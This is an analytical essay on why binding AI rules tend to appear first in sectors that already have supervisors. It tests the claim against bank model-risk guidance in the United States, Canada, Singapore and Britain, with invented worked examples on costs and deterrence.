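# Why binding AI rules tend to appear first in sectors with existing supervisors

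## The claim, the powers behind it and how to test it

A binding rule on artificial intelligence is a duty set by a statute, regulation, order or licence condition, and breaching it has legal consequences. Such rules are still the minority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the provisions it catalogued had no binding force. Binding rules have appeared at different times in different fields. One hypothesis is that they come first where a public body already licenses firms, inspects them and can punish them, as in banking, medicine and aviation, and that other fields get binding rules later or get advice instead.

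The hypothesis matters most for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they have had no supervisor of their own. If binding rules depend on an existing supervisor, these labs should be among the last companies to face them, however dangerous their products turn out to be. If the order has some other cause, such as higher stakes in banking and medicine, the lack of a supervisor is a poor guide to what the labs should expect.

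In a hypothetical case, two firms buy the same AI system to decide who gets a loan. One is a bank, and the other is an online lender in a country that does not license lenders of its type. The bank's supervisor can already ask how the bank tested the system and take action against the bank if the answer is unsatisfactory. Nobody has a comparable right to question the online lender, and creating one might require a new law and a new office.

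### What counts as a supervisor

A supervisor is a public body that already licenses or registers named firms, can inspect them and can sanction them. It needs all three powers. Without the power to inspect, a body that keeps a register has little more than a list of firms. A body that can fine firms but does not know who they are has to wait for complaints.

Banking has an unusually complete written description of a supervisor's job. The Basel Core Principles, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a bank for central banks) publishes as a yardstick for national authorities, call for a public list of licensed banks, full access to a bank's board, managers, staff and records, and a range of sanctions up to revoking the licence. Everyday usage is looser. The British government's *List of UK regulators* (2026) includes any body with statutory regulatory functions, and it counts setting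 standards as one of those functions, alongside inspection, enforcement and licensing.

A ministry drafts bills and writes strategies but, unlike a supervisor, does not usually keep a file on each firm in a trade. (If a ministry houses a licensing office, as some do, that office is the supervisor.) A court can impose heavier penalties than most supervisors can, but it has no inspectors and acts only when somebody brings it a case. Supervisors can often act without a court. The *Glossary of terms* from MBIE, New Zealand's business ministry, gives the suspension of a licence as an example of a response to non-compliance that involves no court. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes technical specifications that are voluntary until a law or a supervisor makes them compulsory.

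Data-protection and consumer-protection authorities are hard to classify. Many can investigate and fine nearly any company but license almost none. If they counted as supervisors, almost every firm would have one, and no observation could contradict the hypothesis. The definition should therefore exclude them, but a careful test should still record them, because a field with a strong consumer authority is still subject to legal oversight.

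Licensing power is the power to grant, condition, suspend or withdraw the permission that a firm or product needs to operate. Its strictest form is prior approval, under which nobody may use a product until an authority has cleared it. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), a set of principles, treats licences and permits as a special kind of enforcement tool because officials use them before operations start and they restrict access to a market.

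A sector rule governs one field, such as banking or medical devices, and covers the AI that firms use there. A general AI law regulates AI itself, across fields.

### From statute to advice

Rules have different levels of legal force, and South Korea has examples of several. The highest is a statute, which a legislature passes. Korea's AI Framework Act of 2025 is a statute and a general AI law. The next level is a regulation, which the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes as law that a person or body other than parliament makes within the framework of an enabling Act. Korea's Enforcement Decree of 2026 fits that description. The Act exempts AI that serves only national defence or security, but the Decree sets out what the exemption covers.

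A licence condition or a prior approval binds one firm or one product at a time. In the standard example, no company may legally market a prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has declared it "safe and effective" for its intended uses. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007) puts this power at the centre of the agency's history.

Enforceable guidance creates no legal duty of its own, but it comes from a supervisor that can act against firms that ignore it. Korea's 2026 guidelines on AI in finance ask financial companies to report immediately any AI incident that could grow into a risk to the financial system. The guidelines are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for failing to report. Schwab and colleagues nonetheless place them among the documents with enforceable provisions, and bank supervisors' guidance on testing statistical models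 belongs in the same category. The weakest category is advisory guidance, which makes recommendations with no enforcement power behind them. India's FREE-AI report, which also deals with AI in finance, is an example, because it was written by an advisory committee and a bank that disregards it is not disregarding a supervisor.

Wording is a poor guide to whether a rule is enforceable. Schwab and colleagues code a "should" as enforceable only if the body that issued it holds enforcement powers. They reason that a financial supervisor writes to firms already on its register, through a channel both sides use routinely, about a harm it already has a mandate to prevent. A firm that ignores the note can expect to be asked about it at the next meeting. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because the researchers coded documents and did not observe how firms responded to them.

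The steps describe legal form, which doesn't always match how severe the consequences are. A refused approval can end a product that took ten years to develop, while the fine under a statute may be too small for a large company to notice. The steps correspond more closely to who has to agree. A legislature must pass a statute, but a supervisor can usually write guidance, and often attach a condition to a licence, on its own authority.

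Enforceable guidance comes from supervisors by definition, so an analyst who counts it as binding puts supervised sectors ahead before looking at any evidence. The strict version of the hypothesis covers only duties in statutes, regulations, orders and licence conditions. A wider version also includes enforceable guidance, but defending it requires separate evidence that firms change what they do in response.

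### Adopted, applied, enforced

"First" is also ambiguous. A rule is adopted first if it becomes law, or a supervisor issues it, before comparable rules elsewhere. It is applied first if it takes effect sooner, so that firms have to comply and somebody starts checking. It is enforced first if an authority acts sooner on a breach, by ordering a change, refusing an approval, imposing a fine or revoking a licence.

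These dates can be years apart, so which rule came first can depend on which date is used. For example, a legislature might pass a general AI law in year 1, with duties that start in year 5. A bank supervisor in the same country might attach a condition to banks' licences in year 2 and examine banks against it in year 3. The general law was adopted first, but the supervisor's condition applied first, and neither has been enforced yet.

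Adoption is the easiest to date because texts carry dates, so most comparative evidence concerns adoption. Schwab and colleagues state that they do not observe whether firms file the required reports or whether authorities act on them. Bank supervisors have long known about this gap. The BIS instructs assessors of a country's banking supervision that the existence of laws "alone does not provide sufficient indication" that the country meets the standard, and that they must also look for enforcement. Governments in general have been slower to recognize the gap. The OECD found that most of its members had focused on designing regulations and given little attention to how officials enforce them.

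Enforcement can also change how strong a rule is in practice. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) retells the history of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which the US Congress created in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and left weak more or less by design. Its officials worked with civil-rights groups to bring cases to court, and the courts interpreted the law broadly. As a result, a provision that a dataset of adopted texts would have scored as weak became one of the strongest affirmative-action regimes in the world.

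Counting penalties does not fully solve the problem, because a supervisor that firms fear may rarely need to punish anyone. In *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), an interview with *Pharmaceutical Executive*, Carpenter described companies that abandon a promising compound halfway through clinical trials because they expect the FDA to refuse it. The press seldom reports these decisions, even though the agency's power influenced them. So if a sector has an AI rule but no penalties, firms might be complying, or the supervisor might be neglecting the rule. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as examination findings, withdrawn applications, or systems that firms changed after an inspection.

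### What a supervisor already has

The argument that an existing supervisor leads to earlier rules is mainly about cost. For example, a bank supervisor might want lenders to test AI credit models for errors before using them.

An existing supervisor already has a legal mandate. Under the BIS principles, a supervisor can act when it judges that a bank is engaging, or is likely to engage, in unsafe or unsound practices, whether or not those practices involve AI. It may therefore not need new legislation. It also has a list of every licensed bank, so it knows whom to contact. In a field with no register, officials would first have to find out which firms exist and which of them use AI.

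The supervisor also needs to see what banks are doing. Its rights of access extend to records held by a bank's service providers. This matters for AI because a bank that rents its credit model from a software company cannot refuse a request for records on the grounds that the company holds them. The supervisor also has staff to review those records. The same principles expect it to have a budget for enough skilled staff, regular training and outside experts. An examiner with ten years' experience of credit models will not automatically understand a language model, but training that examiner takes less work than recruiting an inspectorate.

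Finally, the supervisor can penalize a firm that refuses, and the firm knows it. Banks have compliance departments, named contacts and a habit of replying to their supervisors. That habit is easy to overlook because no statute mentions it, and a new agency might need years to build it.

Without an existing supervisor, a government has to build these things or do without them. It must draft a statute, define which firms it covers and get it through a legislature where those firms have allies. It must then fund, staff and house an agency. New Zealand's Legislation Design and Advisory Committee warns drafters to consider the practical, operational and resourcing requirements of running a licensing or approval scheme. Governments seem to prefer to avoid the expense, since most of the bodies that govern AI in Schwab and colleagues' sample existed before they took on that task.

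Relying on existing supervisors limits what the rules cover. The same researchers describe this as gaining enforceability and speed "at the cost of reach". A supervisor's rules bind only the firms it licenses, and existing reporting systems keep their original triggers. If a system covers data breaches, service outages and suspicious transactions, firms may have no duty to report an AI failure that causes none of these, however bad it is. This can be fixed if someone notices the gap. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, told firms to use the existing suspicious-activity channel when the suspicion comes from generative AI or deepfakes.

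### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up figures, that an AI rule becomes more useful as AI spreads, so that its yearly benefit is 2 units in year 1, 4 in year 2, 6 in year 3 and so on. Writing and running the rule costs 4 units if a supervisor exists. If none exists, the government must also pay 5 units for a statute and 9 for an agency, which brings the total to 18. The government adopts the rule in the first year when the yearly benefit covers the total cost.

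| Year | Benefit | Benefit minus cost, with a supervisor (4) | Benefit minus cost, without one (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −16 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −14 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | −8 |
| 8 | 16 | 12 | −2 |
| 9 | 18 | 14 | 0 |

The rule's benefit covers its cost from year 2 with an existing supervisor and from year 9 without one. The seven-year gap is the extra cost of having no supervisor, 14, divided by the yearly growth in benefit, 2. The danger of the AI is the same in both columns.

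The length of the delay depends on the numbers chosen. If the benefit grows by 7 units a year instead of 2, the rule becomes worthwhile in year 1 with a supervisor and in year 3 without, so the supervised sector's lead is shorter when the technology moves fast. If a suitable agency already exists and only the statute is missing, the cost is 9 and the rule becomes worthwhile in year 5. A government that expects to run three similar rules through a new agency could spread the agency's 9 units across them, so that each rule would cost 12 and become worthwhile in year 6. The mechanism therefore implies that rules come later in unsupervised fields, sometimes only slightly later, but not that they never come.

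### The threat of losing a licence

The threat of losing a licence can deter a firm more than a fine, even when the loss is unlikely. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a firm can save 1 million by skipping the tests that a rule requires. In an unsupervised field, it faces a 10 percent chance of a 2 million fine, an expected cost of 200,000, so skipping the tests is profitable. If the firm instead has a licence worth 500 million in future profits and a 0.5 percent chance of losing it, the expected cost is 2.5 million, and skipping the tests is no longer worthwhile. The expected penalty is 12.5 times larger even though the chance of punishment is 20 times smaller. Any chance of revocation above 1 in 500 would outweigh the saving.

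This is simple deterrence, which, as Gunningham (2023) describes it, assumes that firms comply only when they expect to be caught and harshly penalized. Some executives do seem to feel this threat. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* recounts that after an episode with the FDA cut Genentech's value by a quarter overnight, a president of the drug company described the agency as "standing there with a machine gun".

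But this calculation depends on the 0.5 percent figure, which there is good reason to doubt. The criminologist Braithwaite points out in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that revoking a licence is often so drastic that it is politically impossible except after an extraordinary offence, and firms know this. If the firm's lawyers put the chance of revocation for a missing test report at 1 in 10,000, the expected cost drops to 50,000, less than the ordinary fine. A regulator that can impose only a catastrophic penalty may therefore be weaker than one that can impose modest penalties.

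Braithwaite's remedy, which he later developed with Ian Ayres, is the enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, then suspends the licence, and revokes it only as a last resort. Most cases stay at the base of the pyramid because firms can see the penalties above. In the invented case, suppose the supervisor can also suspend a single product, which would cost the firm 30 million, and the firm puts the chance of this at 5 percent. That adds 1.5 million to the expected cost of breaking the rule, so complying is again cheaper, even if nobody believes the supervisor would revoke the licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator relents. Braithwaite thinks this matters because most firms obey the law most of the time just because it is the law, and a regulator that treats them all as cheats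 loses their goodwill.

The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive. In a classification of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, one cluster had enormous powers but rarely or never used them. It included the Reserve Bank, which could take over banks, and a broadcasting tribunal that could shut stations down. Braithwaite called these agencies "Benign Big Guns", but conceded that the data could not measure whether they achieved their goals any better than the rest. He has since listed later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, though he is the theory's own author. Unused powers may also be a sign that a regulator is failing to act. *Part 8 Regulation*, a guide to British regulation, refers to the 2008 financial crisis and the Grenfell Tower fire and criticises many regulators for failing to use the tools they had.

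Prior approval gives a regulator more power than a bigger penalty does. Carpenter stresses the difference between acting on a product already on sale and keeping it off the market in the first place, which very few agencies can do. An agency with this veto doesn't have to find firms, because they must come to it with their data, and delay hurts the applicant. According to Carpenter, this is how the FDA came to shape clinical research and drug marketing around the world with fewer resources than most government agencies. An approval authority can likewise start requiring evidence about an AI algorithm by adding it to what an application must contain.

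### New rules on old institutions

The cost argument resembles what political scientists call layering, one of four types of gradual change that Mahoney and Thelen identify. Layering attaches new rules to existing ones, while displacement replaces the old rules. In conversion, officials put the existing text to a new use. In drift, the text stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances change. A bank supervisor that adds an AI testing duty to its rulebook is layering, while one that announces that its old "unsafe practices" power covers AI models is engaging in conversion.

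On their account, layering is likely where opponents can block wholesale change but cannot stop additions. This fits the hypothesis, because an industry strong enough to block a general AI law may be unable to stop a supervisor from adding a chapter to its handbook. Such additions can also accumulate into a large change. In *Institutional Layering*, a review of the concept, van der Heijden (2011) concludes that it connects theories of slow change with theories of sudden change.

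The rest of the theory is less favourable to the claim. Where opponents are strong, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering if the existing rules leave officials little discretion, and drift if they leave wide discretion. Many supervisors have wide discretion. A powerful industry might therefore keep its supervisor from doing anything about AI while the old rules slowly become less effective, and everyone could still point to the supervisor as proof that the field is under control. Capoccia, who also studies institutional change, similarly argues that existing institutions can enable incumbents to channel, delay or prevent reform. A supervisor makes a new rule easier to adopt, but it can also delay or block one, and case studies are needed to show which effect is stronger.

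### Other reasons the same fields might come first

Governments created supervisors in fields where failures ruin or kill people, and those are also fields where a bad AI system does the most harm. That greater harm could explain why rules appear there first, even if supervisors make no difference. In the worked example, a rule could cost 18 in both fields, so that a supervisor saves nothing, while its benefit grows by 9 units a year in banking and 2 in the other field. Banking would then get its rule in year 2 and the other field in year 9. The supervisor produced the same dates earlier, so the dates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

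Sectors with existing supervisors could also get binding rules first because they used AI earlier. Banks were scoring borrowers with statistical models long before chatbots existed, so their regulators had longer to notice the problems. A test can account for this by measuring the time from widespread use of AI in a sector to its first binding rule, rather than comparing calendar dates. If the supervised sectors' head start disappears, early use explains it.

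Firms may also ask for rules. A hospital that fears blame for a faulty diagnostic system might prefer a clear standard to a vague threat. This explanation is hard to separate from the hypothesis, though, because firms mostly want certainty about an authority that can punish them, so supervision partly creates this demand. Industry demand also cannot fully explain how supervisors get their powers. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that drug companies and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the powers the FDA acquired.

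It is hard to test whether public incidents explain AI rules, because there are so many incidents that an analyst can find one before almost any rule. Schwab and colleagues cite figures from the AI Incident Database, which logged 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The explanation is credible only if the analyst specifies the kind of incident beforehand and also examines similar incidents that led to no rule.

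Electoral politics could produce a different pattern. Politicians act on harms that voters can see, such as fake campaign videos or sexual images of children, and they like to pass statutes that carry their names. If this were the main force, binding rules would cluster around visible harms and election dates, whether or not a supervisor was available. There is some evidence of this. Schwab and colleagues found that AI prohibitions are most concentrated where existing law could be used to introduce them, and their examples are online safety regulation and criminal law. Criminal law has police and courts but no register of licensed firms. Perhaps an existing statute is enough to speed up a new rule, even without a supervisor. This explanation is easily confused with the hypothesis, but if it is right, a field with old law and no supervisor should adopt binding rules about as early as a field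 with both.

### What would count against the hypothesis

Several observations would hurt it:

- A country adopts binding AI rules for an unsupervised field before it adopts any for its banks, hospitals or airlines, though the stakes are no higher there.
- Supervised firms use AI heavily for years and their supervisor writes no rule about it.
- Governments set up new AI agencies quickly and cheaply, so that the large cost in the worked example turns out to be imaginary.
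- Supervisors with strong licensing powers move no sooner than supervisors with weak ones.
- Supervised sectors adopt early, but their examiners never check the rule and never act on a breach. This would leave the claim about adoption standing and sink the claims about application and enforcement.

A supervisor may write no AI rule because its older rules, which mention no technology, already cover the case. If an analyst counts those rules from when they were written, supervised sectors will always come first, because the rules predate AI. But leaving them out makes a supervisor that was already dealing with the problem look slow. It is probably fairest to count an old rule from the date the supervisor first told firms that it covered AI, or first applied it to AI.

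Comparing banking with video games would settle very little, because the two differ in stakes, history with AI, lobbying and voter attention as well as in supervision. A better test compares activities that carry similar risks but are supervised differently. A bank and an unlicensed online lender are one such pair, since the same software can wrongly refuse the same customer at either. Another is a diagnostic program that needs clearance and a wellness app that gives nearly the same advice without it. In the terms of the worked example, the benefit grows at the same rate on both sides of each pair, so any gap between the dates of their rules has to come from cost. If the bank and the lender get their rules at the same time, that would count against the hypothesis.

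Few supervised and unsupervised activities are similar enough to compare, and even in a good pair, one side can affect the other. Firms may move a risky product to the unsupervised side, which makes that side more dangerous and may speed up a rule there. A legislature may also copy a rule for banks and apply it to unsupervised lenders, so that supervision in one field speeds up law in another. Following a single activity over time avoids some of these problems. If a trade comes under a supervisor for reasons unrelated to AI and an AI rule soon follows, the rule did not depend on a change in the stakes or the technology.

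## Banks in the United States, Canada, Singapore and elsewhere

Almost everything that bank supervisors have written about AI is guidance rather than binding rules, even though banking should be the easiest case for the hypothesis. Bank supervisors hold every power in the definition, banks have relied on statistical models for decades, and a bad lending model can do a lot of damage. In 2026, the American supervisors weakened their guidance while Singapore was issuing new guidance and Canadian firms were preparing for a stricter text.

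### Model risk management

Bank supervisors first dealt with AI through their oversight of models. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold against losses and which payments look like money laundering. Model risk is the chance that a bank loses money or makes a bad decision because a model is wrong, or because someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. Model risk management is the set of checks a bank runs to limit that risk.

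Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default within a year, but 350 do. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, chance alone would typically move the count by about 14 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), so a miss of 150 is more than ten times the usual variation. At $5,000 per default, the 150 extra defaults cost the bank $750,000 that it did not price into its loans.

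The figures show that something went wrong, but not why. The developers may have used data from a boom. A recession may have hit all the borrowers at once, so their defaults were not independent. Or a branch may have started using the model on a kind of borrower it was not built for. Somebody who did not build the model has to find the cause, and needs enough standing in the bank to get it fixed.

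In April 2011 two American supervisors wrote these checks down in joint guidance. The Federal Reserve numbered it SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. It had sections on development, validation and governance:

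- Developers should state what a model is for, justify its theory, check its data and test it, including under unusual conditions.
- People independent of the developers should validate it. They should examine the design, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened, as in the example. The bank should review each model at least once a year.
- The board and senior managers should set written policies, keep an inventory of models and have internal auditors check that all this is happening.

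The idea behind the whole document was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective experts with enough influence to force a change.

The checks in the 2011 guidance fit a machine-learning credit model about as well as they fit an older formula, although the guidance was not about AI. Lael Brainard, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, pointed to it in a 2018 speech on AI in finance. In 2021 the agencies listed it among the existing documents relevant to AI when they asked the public how financial firms were using the technology. If an old rule counts from the date a supervisor first applied it to AI, American banks had AI guidance by 2018, six years before the European Union adopted its AI Act. This is probably the best evidence from banking for the wider version of the hypothesis, which includes enforceable guidance.

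### How guidance became pressure

The 2011 guidance created no legal duty, but banks built whole departments around it because examiners checked whether they followed it. In a typical examination, the examiner asks for the bank's model inventory, picks a lending model and reads its validation report. If the validator works for the manager who built the model, the examiner writes this up as a "matter requiring attention", a confidential finding that goes to the bank's board, and the bank has to reply with a plan and a date for fixing the problem.

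If the bank misses the deadline, the supervisor can lower its rating for the quality of its management. A lower rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium and delay its applications to buy other banks or open branches. The supervisor can then issue a public order, and a bank that breaches it risks fines. This is much like Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with most enforcement happening near the bottom and out of public view.

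The public order has a different legal basis from the finding that started the process. Federal law lets supervisors act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, and the guidance helped them describe sound practice. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in the "London Whale" affair, after the office responsible switched to a new risk model that roughly halved the risk it reported. The OCC fined the bank $300 million in 2013 for unsafe or unsound practices, without having to show that the bank had broken the guidance. The failings the OCC listed included weak development and use of models.

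Banks complained that examiners treated guidance as law. In 2018 the agencies stated publicly that guidance does not have the force of law. Two trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, then petitioned them to turn that statement into a regulation, and in 2021 the agencies did so. These rules are the clearest binding ones in the history of American model guidance, and they restrain the supervisors. Examiners may cite guidance as an example of sound conduct, but they may not criticize a bank, or bring an enforcement action, merely because it did not follow the guidance.

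How much this changed is debatable. An examiner can no longer fault a bank for not following the guidance, but can still write that it is unsafe to use a lending model that nobody independent checks. The examiner now has to argue that the missing check is dangerous, and the bank can dispute that.

### The American retreat of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the OCC's examiner handbook chapter on models, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

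The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps much of the 2011 content, including development, validation, governance and the idea of effective challenge, but its wording is softer. The agencies wrote in 2011 that banks should keep an inventory of their models, and they now describe keeping one as "common industry practice". The new guidance drops the annual review and lets the timing of validation depend on the model and on practical constraints. If the business need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validating it, with extra attention to its limits. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

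The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence, on the grounds that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other forms of AI. It therefore applies to a machine-learning model that scores loan applications but not to a language model that interviews the applicant and drafts the decision, even if both are used in the same loan process.

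The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", which may be the most important point for a bank's lawyers. A footnote still allows supervisors to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Under another footnote, banks decide through their own risk management what controls to put on tools outside the guidance, which would include a chatbot.

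The legal position is close to where the 2021 rules left it, but the signal to banks has changed. A risk manager could once win a budget by warning that examiners would write the bank up. The examiners' agencies now say they will not do so, at least not for departing from the 2026 text. Under the definitions used so far, the 2011 text was enforceable guidance. The 2026 text comes from the same supervisors, with the same powers, but their promise not to use those powers over departures from it puts it close to advisory guidance. Whether guidance is enforceable apparently depends on the supervisor's intentions as well as its powers.

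The agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have done so. It would be their second such request in about five years, and it could not fill the gap by itself because it would only collect comments.

Some people close to banking think the gap matters less than it seems. Stanley (2026), in the *American Banker* piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators find it impractical to write definitive guidance on a technology moving this fast, but argues that banks still have to face up to the risks. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.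 Both are opinion pieces, but the footnote on unsafe practices supports them. If they are right, a supervisor's general powers can partly substitute for an AI rule, and a supervised sector could go a long time without one.

### Examiners without a rule

Events later in 2026 fit that view, up to a point. American supervisors asked banks more questions after cutting back the written guidance. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use. These materials reach many banks below the $30 billion mark, because state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In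 October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

On 4 November, less than seven months after leaving generative AI out of its guidance, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for evaluating the technology in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses a term introduced by an executive order published in October 2026, which applied it to what federal law had called artificial intelligence, together with its promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The OCC is not using the term to mean that banks have systems more intelligent than people.

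In the framework, the OCC (2026) notes that it is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the rest. It has sixteen components, including permitted uses, human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and outside vendors. An examiner using it would want to know:

- what the bank allows an AI agent to do;
- what would happen if the agent got it wrong;
- who is watching, and who answers for it;
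- how the bank would contain a failure and keep its critical business running;
- what evidence there is that the controls work.

The OCC suggests ranking systems by the harm they could do rather than by how advanced they are. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible, and it also avoids a problem the agencies raised in April, because an examiner can ask what happens when a system fails even if the technology changes too fast to define.

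However, the framework is very weak as a rule for banks. The OCC writes that the intensity of a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of a failure, where a bank supervisor would once have written "should". Banks do not have to set a separate risk appetite for AI, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate risk category. The document is addressed to examiners and creates no duty for the institutions they examine. If it has any force, it is because banks can read it too and will want to have answers ready.

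It is less clear what happens when a bank has no good answer, because the agencies have also made it harder for examiners to object. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop new policies that require examiners to have stronger grounds for criticizing a bank or taking a criticism further. She worried that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. State attorneys general have taken their complaint to Congress. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

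Counting only the guidance addressed to banks would suggest that the United States retreated from overseeing their use of AI in 2026, but it would miss the examinations. News reports show only that examiners are asking banks about AI. Examination findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many banks have changed a system as a result.

### Canada puts AI inside the definition

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), also already had a guideline on model risk, E-23, for deposit-taking institutions. The new version, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), is dated 11 September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to every federally regulated financial institution, so it extends to life and property insurers as well as banks, trust companies and the Canadian branches of foreign banks.

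Much of the difference from the American text comes from the definition of a model. The American agencies define a model as turning data into "quantitative estimates", while OSFI defines it as turning data into "results", with techniques that include AI and machine learning. A chatbot's letter to a customer is a result but hardly a quantitative estimate. OSFI also uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, which lists "content" among the possible outputs. The guideline therefore covers generative AI without a separate chapter on it.

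Suppose a Canadian bank rents a language model from a software company to answer complaints. Under the guideline, OSFI expects the bank to identify the model by surveying its operations from time to time for models, including those from outside vendors. The bank then gives the model a risk rating that reflects its autonomy and its effect on customers. If the risk is more than negligible, the bank adds the model to an inventory that records its owner, data sources, approved uses, known limits and next review date.

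Before launch, someone independent of the developers should review the system, and someone with the right authority should approve it. For AI models, OSFI adds that owners should consider how explainable the outputs need to be, what other controls to use if the model is a "black box", and whether it could produce biased outcomes. After launch, the bank should monitor for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data, and have a plan for when the model fails. Most of these steps would be familiar to an American bank that had followed the 2011 guidance. OSFI has mostly taken the older discipline and stated that it applies to AI, which is a fair example of the layering that Mahoney and Thelen describe.

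OSFI describes the document as a "principles-based guideline" that "sets out our expectations". Most of its duties use the word "should", and it contains no penalty, so its force has to come from OSFI's other powers. Canada's Bank Act allows the Superintendent to direct a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice, and OSFI decides how closely to supervise an institution based on its own assessment of the institution's risk. This is very like the American arrangement on paper, but OSFI has not promised to refrain from criticizing firms that ignore the guideline. From May 2027, an examiner who finds that a bank has no inventory can hold that against the bank without first having to show that the absence is dangerous.

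### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the central bank and supervises the whole financial sector. It began with non-binding principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. It proposed fuller guidelines on 13 November 2025, took comments until the end of January, and issued the final version on 7 October 2026.

The MAS guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including generative AI and AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). According to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Sections 3 and 4 cover board oversight and the systems for managing AI risk, while Sections 5 and 6 cover controls over the life of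 each AI system and the skills and capacity a firm needs to run those controls.

Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains that under the MAS draft, a firm would list its uses of AI and judge how much each one matters, based on the impact of a failure, the complexity of the technology and how heavily the firm relies on it, including how much autonomy the system has. More important uses would get more testing and closer human oversight. A firm that has not integrated AI into its business could manage with basic policies. MAS kept this proportional approach in the final version, and Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may tailor their methods to their risk profiles.

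Financial institutions in Singapore remain responsible for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop or operate, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The Canadian and US documents also address the bank rather than its supplier, so none of these documents puts a duty on the lab whose model the bank uses.

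Breaking one of MAS's guidelines "is not a criminal offence and does not attract civil penalties", according to MAS's classification of its own instruments, which the compliance site AML-CFT reproduces. However, how well a firm observes the guidelines may affect MAS's overall risk assessment of that firm. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?* gives the same account and adds that breaching MAS's regulations or directions is a criminal offence.

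MAS could have issued a binding instrument on its own authority, but after eight years of work on AI in finance it chose guidelines instead. This fits poorly with the strict version of the hypothesis, since the cost argument suggests that a supervisor with a mandate, a register and a rulebook, all of which MAS had, can easily issue a binding AI rule. Hogan Lovells expects MAS to look at AI governance in routine inspections even without a binding rule. That is a reasonable guess, though the firm has a commercial interest because it sells advice on passing inspections.

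### Britain, the Emirates and South Korea

Britain acted earlier than Canada or Singapore, and its model risk principles contain less about AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published them as Supervisory Statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and the steps a firm takes when a model has known weaknesses.

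The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so, like OSFI's, it can cover a language model. The PRA also expects each firm to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk, which makes it easier to hold someone accountable for a failure.

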